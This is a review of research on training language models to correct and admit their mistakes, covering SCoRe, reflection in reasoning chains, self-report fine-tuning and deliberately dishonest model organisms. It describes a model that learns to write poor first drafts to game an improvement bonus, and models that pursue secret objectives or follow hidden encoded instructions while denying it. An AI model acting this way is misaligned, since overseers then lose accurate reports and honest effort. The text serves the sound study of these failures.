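Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the training traces. In one, an explanation of how to add fractions drifts into Roman aqueducts, breaks off with "Wait, that's not quite right", and then explains common denominators. The researchers masked the off-topic part and fine-tuned a version of Llama-3.1-8B on each of nine mixtures, with traces making up 10% to 90% of the examples. They then steered each version just strongly enough for its first attempts to score about 30 out of 100. Claude Haiku 4.5 divided each response into attempts wherever the Llama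 model explicitly started again, and scored each attempt.

The share of responses that recover successfully is the product of two rates:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \text{restart rate} \times \text{share of restarts that improve the answer}.$$

The restart rate rose steadily with the share of traces in the training data, but the success rate per restart stayed flat, so the model recovered more often only because it restarted more often.

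Adding a sentence to the prompt had much the same effect on the larger Llama-3.3-70B, without any training. The model normally restarted in 7.4% of steered responses and recovered in 3.8%. With an instruction to stop and get back on track if it went off topic, it restarted in 31.7% and recovered in 14.8%. In both cases, about half of the restarts improved the answer.

A control experiment supports the suggestion that continued steering held the success rate down. The researchers gave Llama-3.3-70B the beginning of an off-topic response and let it continue without steering. About 95% of its restarts improved the answer, compared with about 50% under steering. A model that had learned to correct itself might therefore have shown little improvement when tested under steering. The researchers treat the fine-tuning experiment as a trial of a single recipe and suggest that training under active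 steering might do better.

### When a model says it made a mistake

A developer can make a model say "Wait, that's not right" more often by adding traces to the training data, even if the model's retries get no better. Readers will naturally take such remarks as admissions of error, but these experiments give reasons for caution about that reading.

When a steered model said its first attempt was poor, it was still usually right, because first attempts under steering usually were poor. Such a remark is less informative the more often the model also makes it after correct work. Wu and colleagues didn't penalize needless remarks, and the published results for the fine-tuned Llama cover only steered responses.

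Even a low rate of false alarms could matter. Suppose that Qwen multiplies 100 pairs of numbers, taking seven steps for each, and makes one error in each of eight solutions. If it flags 78% of its errors and 1% of the 692 correct steps, it flags about six errors and about seven correct steps, so more than half of its flags are wrong.

When a model writes "Ah! I made a mistake" and then repeats the mistake, the output alone doesn't show whether the remark is honest. The model may have learned to produce the remark in certain contexts without assessing the step, or it may have detected the error but been unable to calculate anything better. Wu and colleagues suggest that a model could have one mechanism for checking a step and another for computing it, with no way for the first to influence the second. In that case, the remark would be honest, even though the model couldn't act on it.

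A model that doesn't remark on an error may also still have recovered from it. With a worked solution in its context, Qwen3-8B recovered from 88.5% of the verified errors that Qiu and Agarwal gave it. In a separate test, they gave three models the same kind of help and asked whether a piece of reasoning was correct so far. The models flagged only 13% to 25.5% of the faulty passages. Replies in the wrong format counted as failures, which lowers these figures somewhat, but a model can clearly reach the right answer without identifying what went wrong.

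### Why pretraining on corrections worked better

Ye and colleagues found gains of 8 to 17 points from pretraining on traces, and they advise against waiting until fine-tuning to train on corrections. The fine-tuning results seem to support this advice, but the experiments differ in several ways at once.

The studies differ first in what they measured. Ye and colleagues' main result is final accuracy, and at least some of their gain probably came from better first attempts. By that measure, the 10-point gains on Sudoku aren't so different from theirs. The most discouraging fine-tuning results come from tests of whether models repair their real errors. Ye and colleagues counted retries but didn't cut solutions off after a real error to see how often the model recovered.

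The stage of training seems to matter less than how much of the model can change. The table shows the average accuracy Ye and colleagues report across all their tests, easy and hard, for traces with an error rate of 0.2.

| Training | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Pretraining on clean examples | 91.8 |
| The same, then LoRA on traces | 85.2 to 92.9 |
| The same, then all weights trained on traces | 96.9 |
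| Pretraining on traces | 96.2 |

Training all the weights let the model catch up, but it did no better than one pretrained on traces for the same total number of tokens. An and colleagues saw a similar limit on LoRA. Expanding their set of questions and corrections improved results only slightly with a memory-saving form of LoRA, but much more when they trained all the weights.

Wu and colleagues trained on at most 41 million tokens (10,000 steps, with batches of four examples of up to 1,024 tokens each). Ye and colleagues used about 39 billion for their medium problems, nearly a thousand times as many. More training might help, but Qwen had already learned to recognize 94% to 100% of planted errors, so more examples of the same kind could have improved that recognition only slightly.

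Model size is a poor explanation, since Ye and colleagues succeeded with a small 12-layer model. But size may matter in fine-tuning. When An and colleagues gave both methods the same number of examples, corrections helped four of their five models. The exception was the smallest, LLaMA-2-7B.

The type of error probably explains part of the difference. In Ye and colleagues' problems, a model can often recover from a false start by choosing one of several other quantities. An addition has only one right result, and a model that repeats the same calculation will often make the same mistake. Sudoku is closer to Ye and colleagues' task because several cells may be ready to fill at once, and planted errors raised accuracy most there. But this doesn't explain why Qwen recognized so few of its real errors in Sudoku.

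A program planted the errors in both experiments, so the source of the errors can't explain the contrast by itself. It may matter in combination with the stage of training. Ye and colleagues' model was trained only on these problems, so its habits and its corrections developed together. A finished model has habits from earlier training, and a program that plants errors can reproduce the mistakes those habits cause without reproducing the reasoning behind them.

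Wu and colleagues considered training on the model's own latest errors instead. They decided against it because it would require an efficient and accurate way to check each step and would closely resemble the reinforcement learning they were trying to avoid.

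## Reinforcement learning of self-correction

Reinforcement learning avoids most of the distribution shift that hinders supervised fine-tuning, but Kumar and colleagues found that it does not prevent behaviour collapse. They designed SCoRe (Self-Correction via Reinforcement Learning) to prevent this collapse, and reported that it produced the first clearly positive net correction gain without outside feedback.

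### Why two attempts collapse into one

Kumar and colleagues started with the simplest form of reinforcement learning for self-correction. The model solves a problem, is told that its solution might contain an error, and solves the problem again. The reward depends only on the second answer, so one would expect that answer to become more accurate than the first.

Accuracy rose on both attempts, but the gap between them didn't grow. The model also soon stopped changing its answer. Repeating a right first answer earns the same reward as correcting a wrong one. Once the model rarely changes its answer, it produces few corrections for training to reward, so the habit is hard to reverse.

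### How SCoRe works

Stage I rewards the second attempt while holding the first close to what the original model would have written. Its objective is

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\, r_2 - \beta_2\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

Here $r_2$ is 1 if the second answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, $x$ is the problem, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the model's probabilities for first attempts have moved from the original model's. The weight $\beta_2$ was 0.1 for mathematics and 0.25 for code. A much weaker penalty, with a weight of 0.01, applies to both attempts throughout training.

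With the first attempt held fixed, the model can increase its reward only by improving the second. This decouples the two attempts before Stage II begins, though it forgoes the improvement in the second attempt that a better first attempt would usually bring.

Stage II rewards both attempts and adds a bonus:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\, r_1 + r_2 + \alpha\,(r_2 - r_1) - \beta_1\,(D_1 + D_2)\Big].$$

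$D_1$ and $D_2$ are the divergences for the two attempts, $\beta_1$ is the weak penalty of 0.01, and $\alpha$ is 10. The table gives the rewards without the penalties.

| First answer | Second answer | Reward for first attempt | Reward for second attempt, without bonus | Reward for second attempt, with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong | Right | 0 | 1 | 11 |
| Right | Wrong | 1 | 0 | −10 |
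| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Correcting a wrong first answer earns 11 points in total, while two right answers earn only 2. A model trained on the total could therefore score higher by failing its first attempt on purpose. SCoRe avoids this by crediting each attempt only with its own reward, so the first attempt is rewarded only for being right.

The bonus appears to reward keeping a right answer as strongly as repairing a wrong one. With it, the second attempt's reward is $r_2 + 10(r_2 - r_1) = 11r_2 - 10r_1$, and $r_1$ is already settled when the model begins that attempt. If the first answer was wrong, a right second answer earns 11 and a wrong one earns 0. If the first answer was right, a right second answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns −10. The difference is 11 points in both cases, so averaged over many samples, the bonus makes the second attempt count eleven times as much as it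 otherwise would.

Kumar and colleagues also tried crediting the first attempt with 80% of the second attempt's reward, with $\alpha$ set to 1, and the model collapsed again. The first attempt then earned 1.8 points if both answers were right and 1.6 if it was wrong and the second attempt corrected it, so answering correctly the first time still earned more.

### What improved

As in their fine-tuning experiments, Kumar and colleagues tested Gemini 1.5 Flash on 500 problems from the MATH benchmark and Gemini 1.0 Pro on HumanEval. All figures are percentages of problems.

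| Measure | MATH, before | MATH, after | HumanEval, before | HumanEval, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-attempt accuracy | 52.6 | 60.0 | 53.7 | 52.4 |
| Second-attempt accuracy | 41.4 | 64.4 | 56.7 | 64.6 |
| Net correction gain | −11.2 | +4.4 | +3.0 | +12.2 |
| Wrong to right | 4.6 | 5.8 | 7.9 | 15.2 |
| Right to wrong | 15.8 | 1.4 | 4.9 | 3.0 |

On MATH, SCoRe raised the net gain from self-correction by 15.6 points. Of these, 14.4 came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones and only 1.2 from correcting more wrong answers. Second-attempt accuracy rose by 23 points, but 11.2 of these made up for the accuracy the original model lost by revising its answers. The other 11.8 points are the improvement over the original model's first answers, with 7.4 from better first attempts and 4.4 from revision.

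The paper's text gives different repair rates from its table, 14.5% after training and 9.5% before. These appear to be shares of the wrong first answers, because 5.8% is 14.5% of the 40.0% of problems that the trained model first got wrong. The same calculation gives 9.7% for the original model. The trained model repaired 29 of 200 wrong answers and the original repaired 23 of 237. That difference could be due to chance, but the drop in spoiled answers from 79 to 7 is too large for chance to explain.

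The HumanEval results are better evidence that a model can learn to repair its errors. First-attempt accuracy fell slightly, so better first attempts can't explain the gain. The model repaired 25 of its 78 wrong programs, compared with 13 of 76 before training. It had trained on a different set of programming tasks, so the ability carried over to new problems. A model trained with Pair-SFT repaired another model's programs almost as well as one trained with SCoRe (60.6%), but it didn't get better at repairing its own.

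Programs may also be easier to check than solutions to mathematics problems. In one HumanEval task, the model had to decide whether any rotation of one word appears inside another. Its first program looked for endings of the word instead of rotations, so it would have found the "d" of "abd" in "abcd" and answered yes. The task description listed this pair as an example, with the answer no. The second program built the rotations correctly. A model could have caught the error by working through the example, but competition mathematics problems rarely include such examples.

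Earlier claims of self-correction often failed once researchers accounted for the extra computation, so Kumar and colleagues compared two ways of using 32 solutions per problem. Sampling all 32 separately and taking the most common answer raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while sampling 16 and revising each one once raised it by 10.5. Further rounds of revision helped only slightly before accuracy levelled off.

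They also removed parts of the method one at a time and measured the effect on MATH.

| Training | First attempt (%) | Second attempt (%) | Net correction gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | +4.4 |
| Without the bonus | 60.0 | 62.6 | +2.6 |
| Without Stage I | 59.2 | 61.4 | +2.2 |
| STaR in place of reinforcement learning in Stage II | 56.2 | 58.4 | +2.2 |
| Reinforcement learning on single attempts only | 61.8 | 59.4 | −2.4 |

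The model in the last row never practised revising, but training it to answer correctly still reduced the accuracy lost through revision from 11.2 points to 2.4. That reduction is more than half of SCoRe's total improvement. The bonus and Stage I each account for about two points of net correction gain, or roughly ten problems, so their individual effects are uncertain.

### Rewards that encourage bad first drafts

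Later work confirmed that a bonus for improvement can backfire. *MM-ReCoder* (2026) describes a model that writes code to reproduce a chart, looks at the result and revises the code. When the experimenters scored the whole sequence together and added a small improvement bonus, the model learned to write extremely poor first drafts. Counting the first draft's score towards the reward partly stopped this. Another version, trained on a mix of single drafts and revisions, repeated its first output in 63% of cases and improved by 0.05% on average. The remedy resembles SCoRe in that it first trains only the revision, then both the first draft and the revision.

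Cho, Kang and colleagues (2025) found in *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models* that the first stage of SCoRe fails on a small model. Before training, Qwen2.5-1.5B hardly revised its programs. When asked to correct them, it fixed 1.4% and broke 0.6%. When its second program was wrong, it was almost identical to the first 93% of the time, compared with 32% for Gemini 1.5 Flash. During Stage I, the divergence penalty rose sharply and the reward fell to zero.

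Cho and colleagues suggest that when the two attempts are nearly the same text, a penalty that limits changes to the first also limits changes to the second. To check this, they fine-tuned a copy of the model to write second programs that differed from its first ones, and further training of that copy stayed stable. The result suggests that SCoRe needs a model that already revises sometimes, even if badly.

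Their alternative, CoCoS, drops the penalty that pins the first attempt and gives both attempts a shared reward,

$$R = \gamma r_1 + (r_2 - r_1) = r_2 - 0.5\,r_1 \quad \text{for } \gamma = 0.5,$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are now the shares of tests that each program passes. This gives credit for partial progress. If a program passes either all of its tests or none, a repair earns 1, two right programs earn 0.5, two wrong ones earn 0, and a spoiled program costs 0.5.

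Repairing a wrong program still gets a higher reward than being right twice, so the reward doesn't rule out deliberate failure. If the model keeps a right program with probability $k$ and repairs a wrong one with probability $c$, its expected reward is $k - 0.5$ after a right first program and $c$ after a wrong one. Failing on purpose therefore raises the expected reward only if $c$ exceeds $k - 0.5$. A small model that copies most of its programs is far from that point, though a model very good at repairs might reach it. Cho and colleagues report improvements of 35.8% over their baselines on MBPP, a set of basic Python tasks, and 27.7% on HumanEval. They attribute these to both better first programs and successful revision.

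### Does the ability carry over to an argument?

In *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) reimplemented SCoRe on two open models and tested whether it helped them respond to objections. SCoRe raised the accuracy of first answers on nine benchmarks from 53.3% to 55.3% for Qwen3-8B and from 27.0% to 32.9% for Gemma-2 9B. In the main test, 17 challengers argued against each model's answers to 327 questions, sometimes rightly and sometimes wrongly, and the model then gave a final answer.

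A model can do better on such a test just because its first answers are better. After separating out that effect, Abbasloo and Cheng found that changes in decisions about the objections contributed −1.29 points for Qwen and +0.17 for Gemma. When Qwen faced its own counterarguments in another test, the SCoRe version gave up a right answer on 12.2% of questions, and the original model on 10.3%.

SCoRe doesn't train a model to weigh objections, so this tests transfer. The reimplementation also ran for only 250 training steps on Qwen and 100 on Gemma, while Kumar and colleagues used 3,000 for mathematics. Still, if SCoRe had taught these models a general ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, it should have helped at least a little here.

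Abbasloo and Cheng's own method trains on objections directly. The model answers, argues against its answer, judges whether the objection's answer is right, and answers again. Both answers and the judgment are rewarded. When every version of Qwen faced the same objections, this training raised the share of right answers that Qwen kept when the objection was wrong from 53.4% to 89.4%. But when Qwen's answer was wrong and the objection was right, it ended with the right answer only 58.3% of the time, down from 84.0%. The average of the two rates rose by 5 points for Qwen and by 17 for Gemma. Qwen became slightly better at judging objections and much less likely to change its answer. Rewarding correct judgments, rather than just requiring a judgment, didn't raise Qwen's average.

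### Revision inside a chain of thought

Most reasoning models write one long chain of thought, often with remarks such as "Wait", instead of making two separate attempts. Reinforcement learning rewards them for a correct final answer. If this training teaches self-correction, the correction should happen inside the chain.

Kang and colleagues looked for self-correction in 3,427 solutions from each of eight reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters. Another language model marked every line that stated a possible final answer, and the researchers compared each answer with the next to see whether rechecking had changed it. More than 90% of the rechecks left the answer unchanged, and usually fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

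The 2% figure understates how useful reflection is, because most rechecks concern answers that are already right. The net gain equals 7% to 19% of wrong first answers, depending on the model. The gain also depends heavily on the test's difficulty. Qwen3-8B improved from 92.2% to 97.4% on an easier test, which removes about two-thirds of its errors, but only from 81.7% to 82.1% on the 2024 AIME, a difficult high-school competition. Some of the gain on the easier test may come from marking errors, since human checkers rejected about 6% of the answers that the other model had marked.

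Stopping Qwen3-8B after its first answer tests more directly whether reflection helps. Doing so used 30% fewer tokens but lowered average accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9%, so reflection does improve accuracy somewhat.

Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *FoE*, reached a harsher conclusion from five models on two difficult tests. They found that later solutions in a chain corrected only about 1% to 8% of wrong first solutions, and made right ones wrong more often than the reverse. This conflicts with Kang and colleagues' results even for the same model and test, since they found that reflection raised Qwen3-8B's score on the 2025 AIME by 2.9 points. Some of the disagreement may arise because one study divides the chain at every stated answer and the other divides it into whole solutions. Jiang and colleagues report accuracy gains from a method that discards later solutions, but the method also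 changes how the model writes its first solution, so those gains don't resolve the disagreement.

Kang and colleagues also compared two models before and after reinforcement learning. A 7-billion-parameter model gained 7.7 points in first-answer accuracy and 0.1 from reflection, and a 32-billion-parameter model gained 4.6 and 0.3. Fine-tuning on longer reflections had also mainly improved the first answer. When DeepSeek-R1 instead of Qwen3-8B wrote the training texts, reflection accounted for a larger share of the improvement, but only 1.15 of 3.8 points.

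However, a "first answer" in a chain of thought is different from a first attempt in SCoRe. Qwen3-8B wrote about 7,900 tokens on average before stating any answer. If it fixed a wrong step before then, Kang and colleagues' method would count the result as a better first answer. Their results show that reinforcement learning does little to improve how models recheck a finished answer, but do not establish how much it improves correction before that answer.

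d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked at the whole chain. They trained small Qwen and Llama models with reinforcement learning, saved copies along the way, and had GPT-4o look for places where a solution abandoned one strategy for another. Such shifts appeared in about 6% of more than a million solutions and didn't become more common or more helpful as training went on.

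For the smallest model, 2.57% of solutions with a shift were correct, compared with 16.44% of those without one. Much of that gap arises because shifts were most common in sliding-block puzzles, which the model almost never solved. On mathematics alone, the figures were 14.4% and 32.7%. When the researchers compared solutions to the same problem, the estimated gap was about 8 points. Even that doesn't prove that changing strategy does harm, since a model may be more likely to change strategy when a solution is already going badly. The training was also fairly weak, raising this model's mathematics accuracy only from 31% to 35%.

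Telling the model to reconsider worked better. A second pass with such an instruction raised its accuracy on MATH from 32.2% to 40.6%, with 50,574 solutions going from wrong to right and 23,500 from right to wrong. That was about 23% of the initially wrong solutions and about 23% of the initially right ones, so accuracy rose because the model started with about twice as many wrong solutions as right ones.

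Some evidence is more favourable to reinforcement learning. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, compared a 4-billion-parameter model before and after training. Its use of "Wait" rose from 0.3 to 5.7 times per solution, and its accuracy on AIME problems rose from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then let the untrained model write the solutions but substituted the trained model's token wherever the two models' top choices differed, about 4% of the time. This recovered 90.5% of the gain. Inserting words like "Wait" by fixed rules did not reproduce the benefit. The trained model may have learned when a check is worth making, although many of the borrowed tokens were unrelated to checking.

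Self-correction may also depend on how training assigns credit. *Know When to Stop* (2026) describes a method that assigns credit separately to segments of the reasoning chain. On AIME problems, models trained this way often had high rates of correcting a wrong intermediate answer in the final one. A rival method that rewarded short solutions lost accuracy on these problems, which the paper attributes to weaker self-correction.

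### Noticing errors and admitting them

On MATH, the model trained with SCoRe repaired 14.5% of its wrong answers and spoiled 2.3% of its right ones. These rates don't establish that it learned to recognize its errors, because a model that rarely changes any answer will also spoil very few. Distinguishing recognition from caution requires knowing how often the model changed its wrong answers, but the published rates omit changes from one wrong answer to another. The doubling of repairs on HumanEval is better evidence of recognition, though a model can also repair a program by rewriting it without finding the fault.

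The studies of reasoning models give little sign that the models really search for errors when they recheck a finished answer. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 corrected only five of its failures by checking after it had answered, and all five corrections were to formatting. When the model had failed to correct itself, asking for a fuller analysis, including what caused the error and what else might work, could improve the result.

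Jiang and colleagues told Qwen3-8B that there was an error. While it was still working on its first solution, it genuinely corrected the error 67.1% of the time. In later solutions, it mostly changed the wording but kept the same faulty reasoning (64.2%) or refused to correct the error (31.1%).

None of this measures whether a model would admit an error to a user, and SCoRe doesn't reward it for doing so. Its mathematics prompt instructs the model to "only output the final solution", so acknowledging the mistake would break that instruction. A reasoning model can write a remark such as "Wait" in its working and leave it out of the final reply. Abbasloo and Cheng's rulings come closest to an admission, but they concern the objection's answer, and a model can be right to reject an objection even when its own answer is also wrong.

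## Fine-tuning models to admit wrong answers

Correction traces and rewards for a right second answer don't cover the case where a user asks whether a finished answer was correct. Admission examples do, and a developer can make them easily from questions with known answers. It is an open question whether a model that learns to say "No, that was wrong" about school facts would also become more honest about things it has a reason to hide, or would only learn when to answer "No" to this kind of question.

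### Self-report fine-tuning

Li and colleagues call their method self-report fine-tuning. Their questions are at high-school level and cover 12 subjects. Two examples use a question that asks for the term for cell death due to injury or disease. In one, the model correctly answers "necrosis" and then confirms that it was telling the truth. In the other, it answers "apoptosis" and then says that it was not telling the truth. Li and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 for three passes over 770 such examples, with the false answers included in the loss.

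The researchers then tested the trained model on 400 new questions of the same kind, and it gave false answers to 39% of them. When they inserted a right or false answer as its first reply and asked about that answer, the model told the truth 96% of the time, compared with about 99% for GPT-4.1 before training. The training therefore didn't make the model better at recognizing or admitting plain factual errors, which it could already do when asked.

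The gain appeared in a very different setting. Li and colleagues ran four long tasks in which the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation, gave the model a second objective and told it to keep that objective secret. They then asked the model directly whether it had a secret objective. They scored the replies with

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

where the precision $P$ is the share of admissions that are true and the recall $R$ is the share of secret objectives that the model admits. The score rose from 0, because the untrained model denied everything, to 0.98. In conversations without a secret objective, the trained model falsely admitted to one 0% to 1% of the time. Half of the conversations involved a secret objective, so these figures imply that the model admitted it in about 96% or 97% of cases.

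The score depended on the wording of the question. It was between 0.81 and 0.89 when Li and colleagues asked about honesty or compliance with rules, but only 0.32 and 0.55 on two questions about harm. Some of the objectives, such as booking overpriced flights, weren't clearly harmful. Li and colleagues also suspect that earlier training makes models reluctant to call themselves harmful or unsafe.

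The training changed only what the model reported. The model pursued its secret objectives as successfully as before, and it admitted them whether or not it had achieved them.

Another possible explanation for the admissions is that training made the model less obedient to system prompts, since the order to keep the secret came from one. Li and colleagues tested this with 247 prompts, none involving lies, in which the user asked for something the system prompt ruled out. GPT-4.1 followed the system prompt in 72% of cases before training and 61% after. The researchers think this weaker obedience contributed to the admissions but isn't the main cause. The 11-point drop looks small beside the rise in admissions from 0% to about 97%, although the model may abandon an instruction to deceive more easily than an ordinary one. In a cleaner test, the model's reason to conceal something would not come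 from its instructions.

### What the wider effect depends on

Li and colleagues repeated the training with the false answers masked, so that the model learned only the truthful replies. Detection of secret objectives fell sharply on two of the four tasks, and follow-up questions no longer drew out any details of the objectives on any task. Some of the effect returned when the training examples included a system prompt telling the model to answer falsely.

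The loss helps explain this. A model that already gives the truthful reply a probability of 0.99 has a loss of about 0.01, so training on that reply changes it very little. Training on the false answers alone lowered the accuracy of the model's replies from 99% to 72%. When the loss includes both, the false answers make the model more likely to misreport, so the truthful replies have more to correct. Li and colleagues suggest that these larger corrections are what carry over to other situations.

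The replies also had to match what the model believed. Li and colleagues chose very hard questions that GPT-4.1 got wrong ten times out of ten, usually with the same wrong answer. Training on replies that matched the truth produced almost no transfer to secret objectives, while training on replies that matched the model's belief restored much of it. So examples marked from an answer key can fail to teach honesty when the model believes its wrong answers, even though every reply is correct.

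Three smaller experiments are consistent with this. Randomly reversing 10% of the replies weakened the transfer, but mixing in an equal amount of ordinary instruction data didn't. When the training examples included an instruction to acknowledge mistakes, the model revealed no details of its objective on two of the four tasks, possibly because it had learned to admit errors only when told to.

### The model's own errors or foreign ones

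A model that gives false answers to 39% of easy questions has little use outside auditing. In a 2026 blog post, Chaurasia, Tan and Li tried to keep the honesty without the false answers by training GPT-4.1 on mistakes it already makes.

They asked GPT-4.1 each question in MMLU-Pro, a large multiple-choice exam, ten times and kept the questions it got right 40% to 80% of the time. They then built two pairs of training sets, one with the options shown (594 questions) and one with free-form answers (488 questions). The two sets in each pair differed only in their wrong answers, which were answers GPT-4.1 had given in one set and options it had never chosen in the other.

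To test the models under pressure, the researchers inserted right or wrong answers to 100 new questions and used a system prompt that told the model to argue for the answer and conceal any mistake. They then asked the model whether the answer was true. They measured discrimination, which is the share of wrong answers the model disowns minus the share of right answers it disowns. A model that always tells the truth scores 100, and one that replies the same way whether the answer is right or wrong scores 0.

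| Wrong answers in training | Discrimination under pressure to conceal | Errors on questions GPT-4.1 had answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign errors | 48 | 48% |
| Own errors | 5 | 11% |
| No training | 5 | 9% |

The choice of 100 questions can't explain a gap of 43 points, but the gap appeared only under strong pressure. Without a system prompt, all three models reliably admitted wrong answers. When the prompt told them only to defend their answer, both trained models still did, but the untrained one didn't, so training on its own errors gave a model some protection. On tasks with a secret objective, the model trained on errors that weren't its own came close to a perfect score, and the one trained on its own errors did much worse.

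The last column shows the downside of this training, measured on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, for the models trained on free-form answers. The original self-report model had a similar error rate of 43%. Li and colleagues found no significant loss on three hard benchmarks when they told the model to reason step by step, so the damage may be limited to short factual answers like those in the training data.

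Chaurasia and colleagues give the untrained error rate as "essentially 0%" in their summary but 9% in their results section. The higher figure is plausible because GPT-4.1 may answer a question correctly on the first try and incorrectly on the second.

### Two meanings of "on-policy"

Li and colleagues conclude that honesty spreads when a model admits on-policy errors, while Chaurasia and colleagues conclude that it spreads better when the errors are off-policy. These findings agree because the two studies use "on-policy" and "off-policy" in nearly opposite senses.

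Li and colleagues count an error as on-policy if training or a prompt leads the model to produce it, while Chaurasia and colleagues do so only if the untrained model makes it spontaneously. GPT-4.1 wrote the false answers used by Li and colleagues on request, to questions it could answer correctly. It wouldn't normally make these mistakes, so they count here as foreign errors.

| What the model learns | Term in Li and colleagues | Term in Chaurasia and colleagues | Transfer to secret objectives |
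|---|---|---|---|
| To write unfamiliar false answers and admit them | On-policy | Off-policy | Strong |
| Only to admit unfamiliar false answers | Off-policy | Not tested | Much weaker |
| To write its usual wrong answers and admit them | No term | On-policy | Much weaker |

The experiment with very hard questions belongs in the last row because GPT-4.1 consistently gave those wrong answers itself. It also produced almost no transfer when the replies followed the answer key. So in two tests with different questions, training on truthful admissions of the model's usual errors did little to improve its honesty elsewhere.

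### Two explanations that failed

The model's belief in its own mistakes does not seem to explain why training on them works less well than training on foreign errors. Chaurasia and colleagues tested this with two more sets of own errors, matched for difficulty. In one, the wrong answers were ones that GPT-4.1 gave only occasionally, with an average belief of 0.13. In the other, the average was 0.65. The first set should have worked better if the problem were that calling the mistakes false contradicts the model's beliefs, as in the experiment with very hard questions. But the two models did almost equally well at admitting secret objectives, and both stayed far below the model trained on foreign errors.

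This test was limited by its few examples and single evaluation. If GPT-4.1 got a question right at least 40% of the time, no wrong answer to that question can have a belief of 0.65, so the researchers must have used other questions or measured belief differently. Foreign errors have a belief near zero by construction, so the experiment can't rule out a difference between disbelieving an answer completely and giving it some credence.

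Another possibility is that the model learned only to reject answers it would give itself, in which case it should reject its own wrong answers and accept foreign ones. Chaurasia and colleagues showed both models wrong answers of both kinds, and each model rejected 89% of the foreign ones. The model trained on its own errors rejected 47% of its own wrong answers, and the model trained on foreign errors rejected 27% of its own.

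This result disproves the explanation. It also matters because users mostly need a model to admit the mistakes it really makes. The model trained on its own errors admitted its usual factual errors 20 points more often than the other model, even though the other model was more honest about secret objectives. However, the test contained only wrong answers, so a model that had learned to doubt whatever it would normally say would also reach 47%. That model would also falsely admit to errors in many right answers.

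All of these results come from GPT-4.1, and most rest on a single training run. Because GPT-4.1 is a closed model, Chaurasia and colleagues couldn't examine its internal states for an explanation. They now hypothesize that what transfers is a general habit of reporting what one believes.

A false answer that the model easily recognizes can be good practice for admitting errors even if it is poor practice for finding them. This may explain why foreign errors have an advantage here, even though models trained on planted errors in Wu and colleagues' experiments still missed most of their real errors in Sudoku.

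### Models built to deceive

Researchers often build dishonest models on purpose because they need cases where they know a model is being dishonest. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques on a diverse suite of dishonest models* (Wang et al., Anthropic, November 2025) compared many methods on 32 of these models.

Their best training method used data unrelated to the secrets in the test. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) reuses this data and prints some of it. In one example, a system prompt tells the model to act as a mechanic who downplays every fault. A user describes grinding brakes and a soft pedal, and the mechanic says there is no rush. The user then asks whether that was honest, and the model admits that it wasn't and recommends an immediate inspection. In the other kind of example, the user asks at the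 start whether the model has any deceptive goals, and the model reveals its instructions.

According to the newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2025), this training raised the average rate of honest responses from 27% to 52%, and adding suitable prompts raised it to 65%. More elaborate methods, including attempts to give the model a separate honest persona, did worse.

Wang and colleagues also tested how well a model could tell lies from truthful statements. They measured the probability that it gives a randomly chosen lie a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen truth, which is 0.5 for guessing. Asking a model to classify its own statements gave 0.82, and the best method, which used a model fine-tuned for honesty, gave 0.88. In later lie-detection research published by Anthropic, fine-tuned detectors barely beat prompted ones in some tests, and larger models with only a prompt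 often did better. Honesty training changes what a model says much more than it improves the model's ability to recognize falsehoods.

### Did the models confess, or forget?

Basani, Tan and Li (2026), in *Brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work*, question how to interpret such gains. They trained Llama-3.3-70B to follow encoded instructions hidden in a user's message and deny having done so. Of 400 test prompts, 176 contained a hidden instruction. The model followed these instructions 81% of the time and admitted doing so in about one case.

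After self-report fine-tuning, the model admitted to a hidden instruction in 59% of these prompts, but it now followed the instruction in only 8%. It made about 103 admissions and followed 14 instructions, so at least 89 admissions came after answers that had ignored the instruction. It also admitted to hidden instructions in 28% of the prompts that contained none. Training on Wang and colleagues' data gave a similar result. The model followed 13% of the instructions and made false admissions in 52% of the prompts with no hidden instruction.

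Some of the admissions made little sense as replies. When Basani and colleagues asked the model whether it had a side objective, it replied that its last answer "was not the truth", a phrase from the training data.

The hidden behaviour was easy to overwrite, even without honesty data. Training on 500 examples from Alpaca, a standard set of ordinary requests and answers, cut the rate of following hidden instructions from 82% to 8%. Using larger LoRA adapters or first merging the behaviour into the weights didn't prevent the loss. A model trained to believe that Ed Sheeran had won an Olympic gold medal also expressed that belief less often after training on Alpaca, 29% of the time instead of 77%.

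Wang and colleagues didn't report whether their models of this kind still followed hidden instructions after honesty training, so part of their gain might come from models that no longer followed them. This doesn't affect Li and colleagues' results in the same way, because their secret objectives were in the system prompt and the trained model pursued them as successfully as before.

Another difficulty is that models trained to lie may not actually be lying. A model trained to say that the sky is green lies only if it still believes that the sky is blue. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving argue that many such models don't meet this condition. They surveyed seven families of these models and, for most, found only limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

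### Honesty training needs something to correct

Sam Marks, whose group at Anthropic produced the study of 32 dishonest models, compared that study with self-report fine-tuning. Marks concluded that training on honest replies can make a model more honest in new situations, but only if the training covers situations where the model would otherwise have been dishonest.

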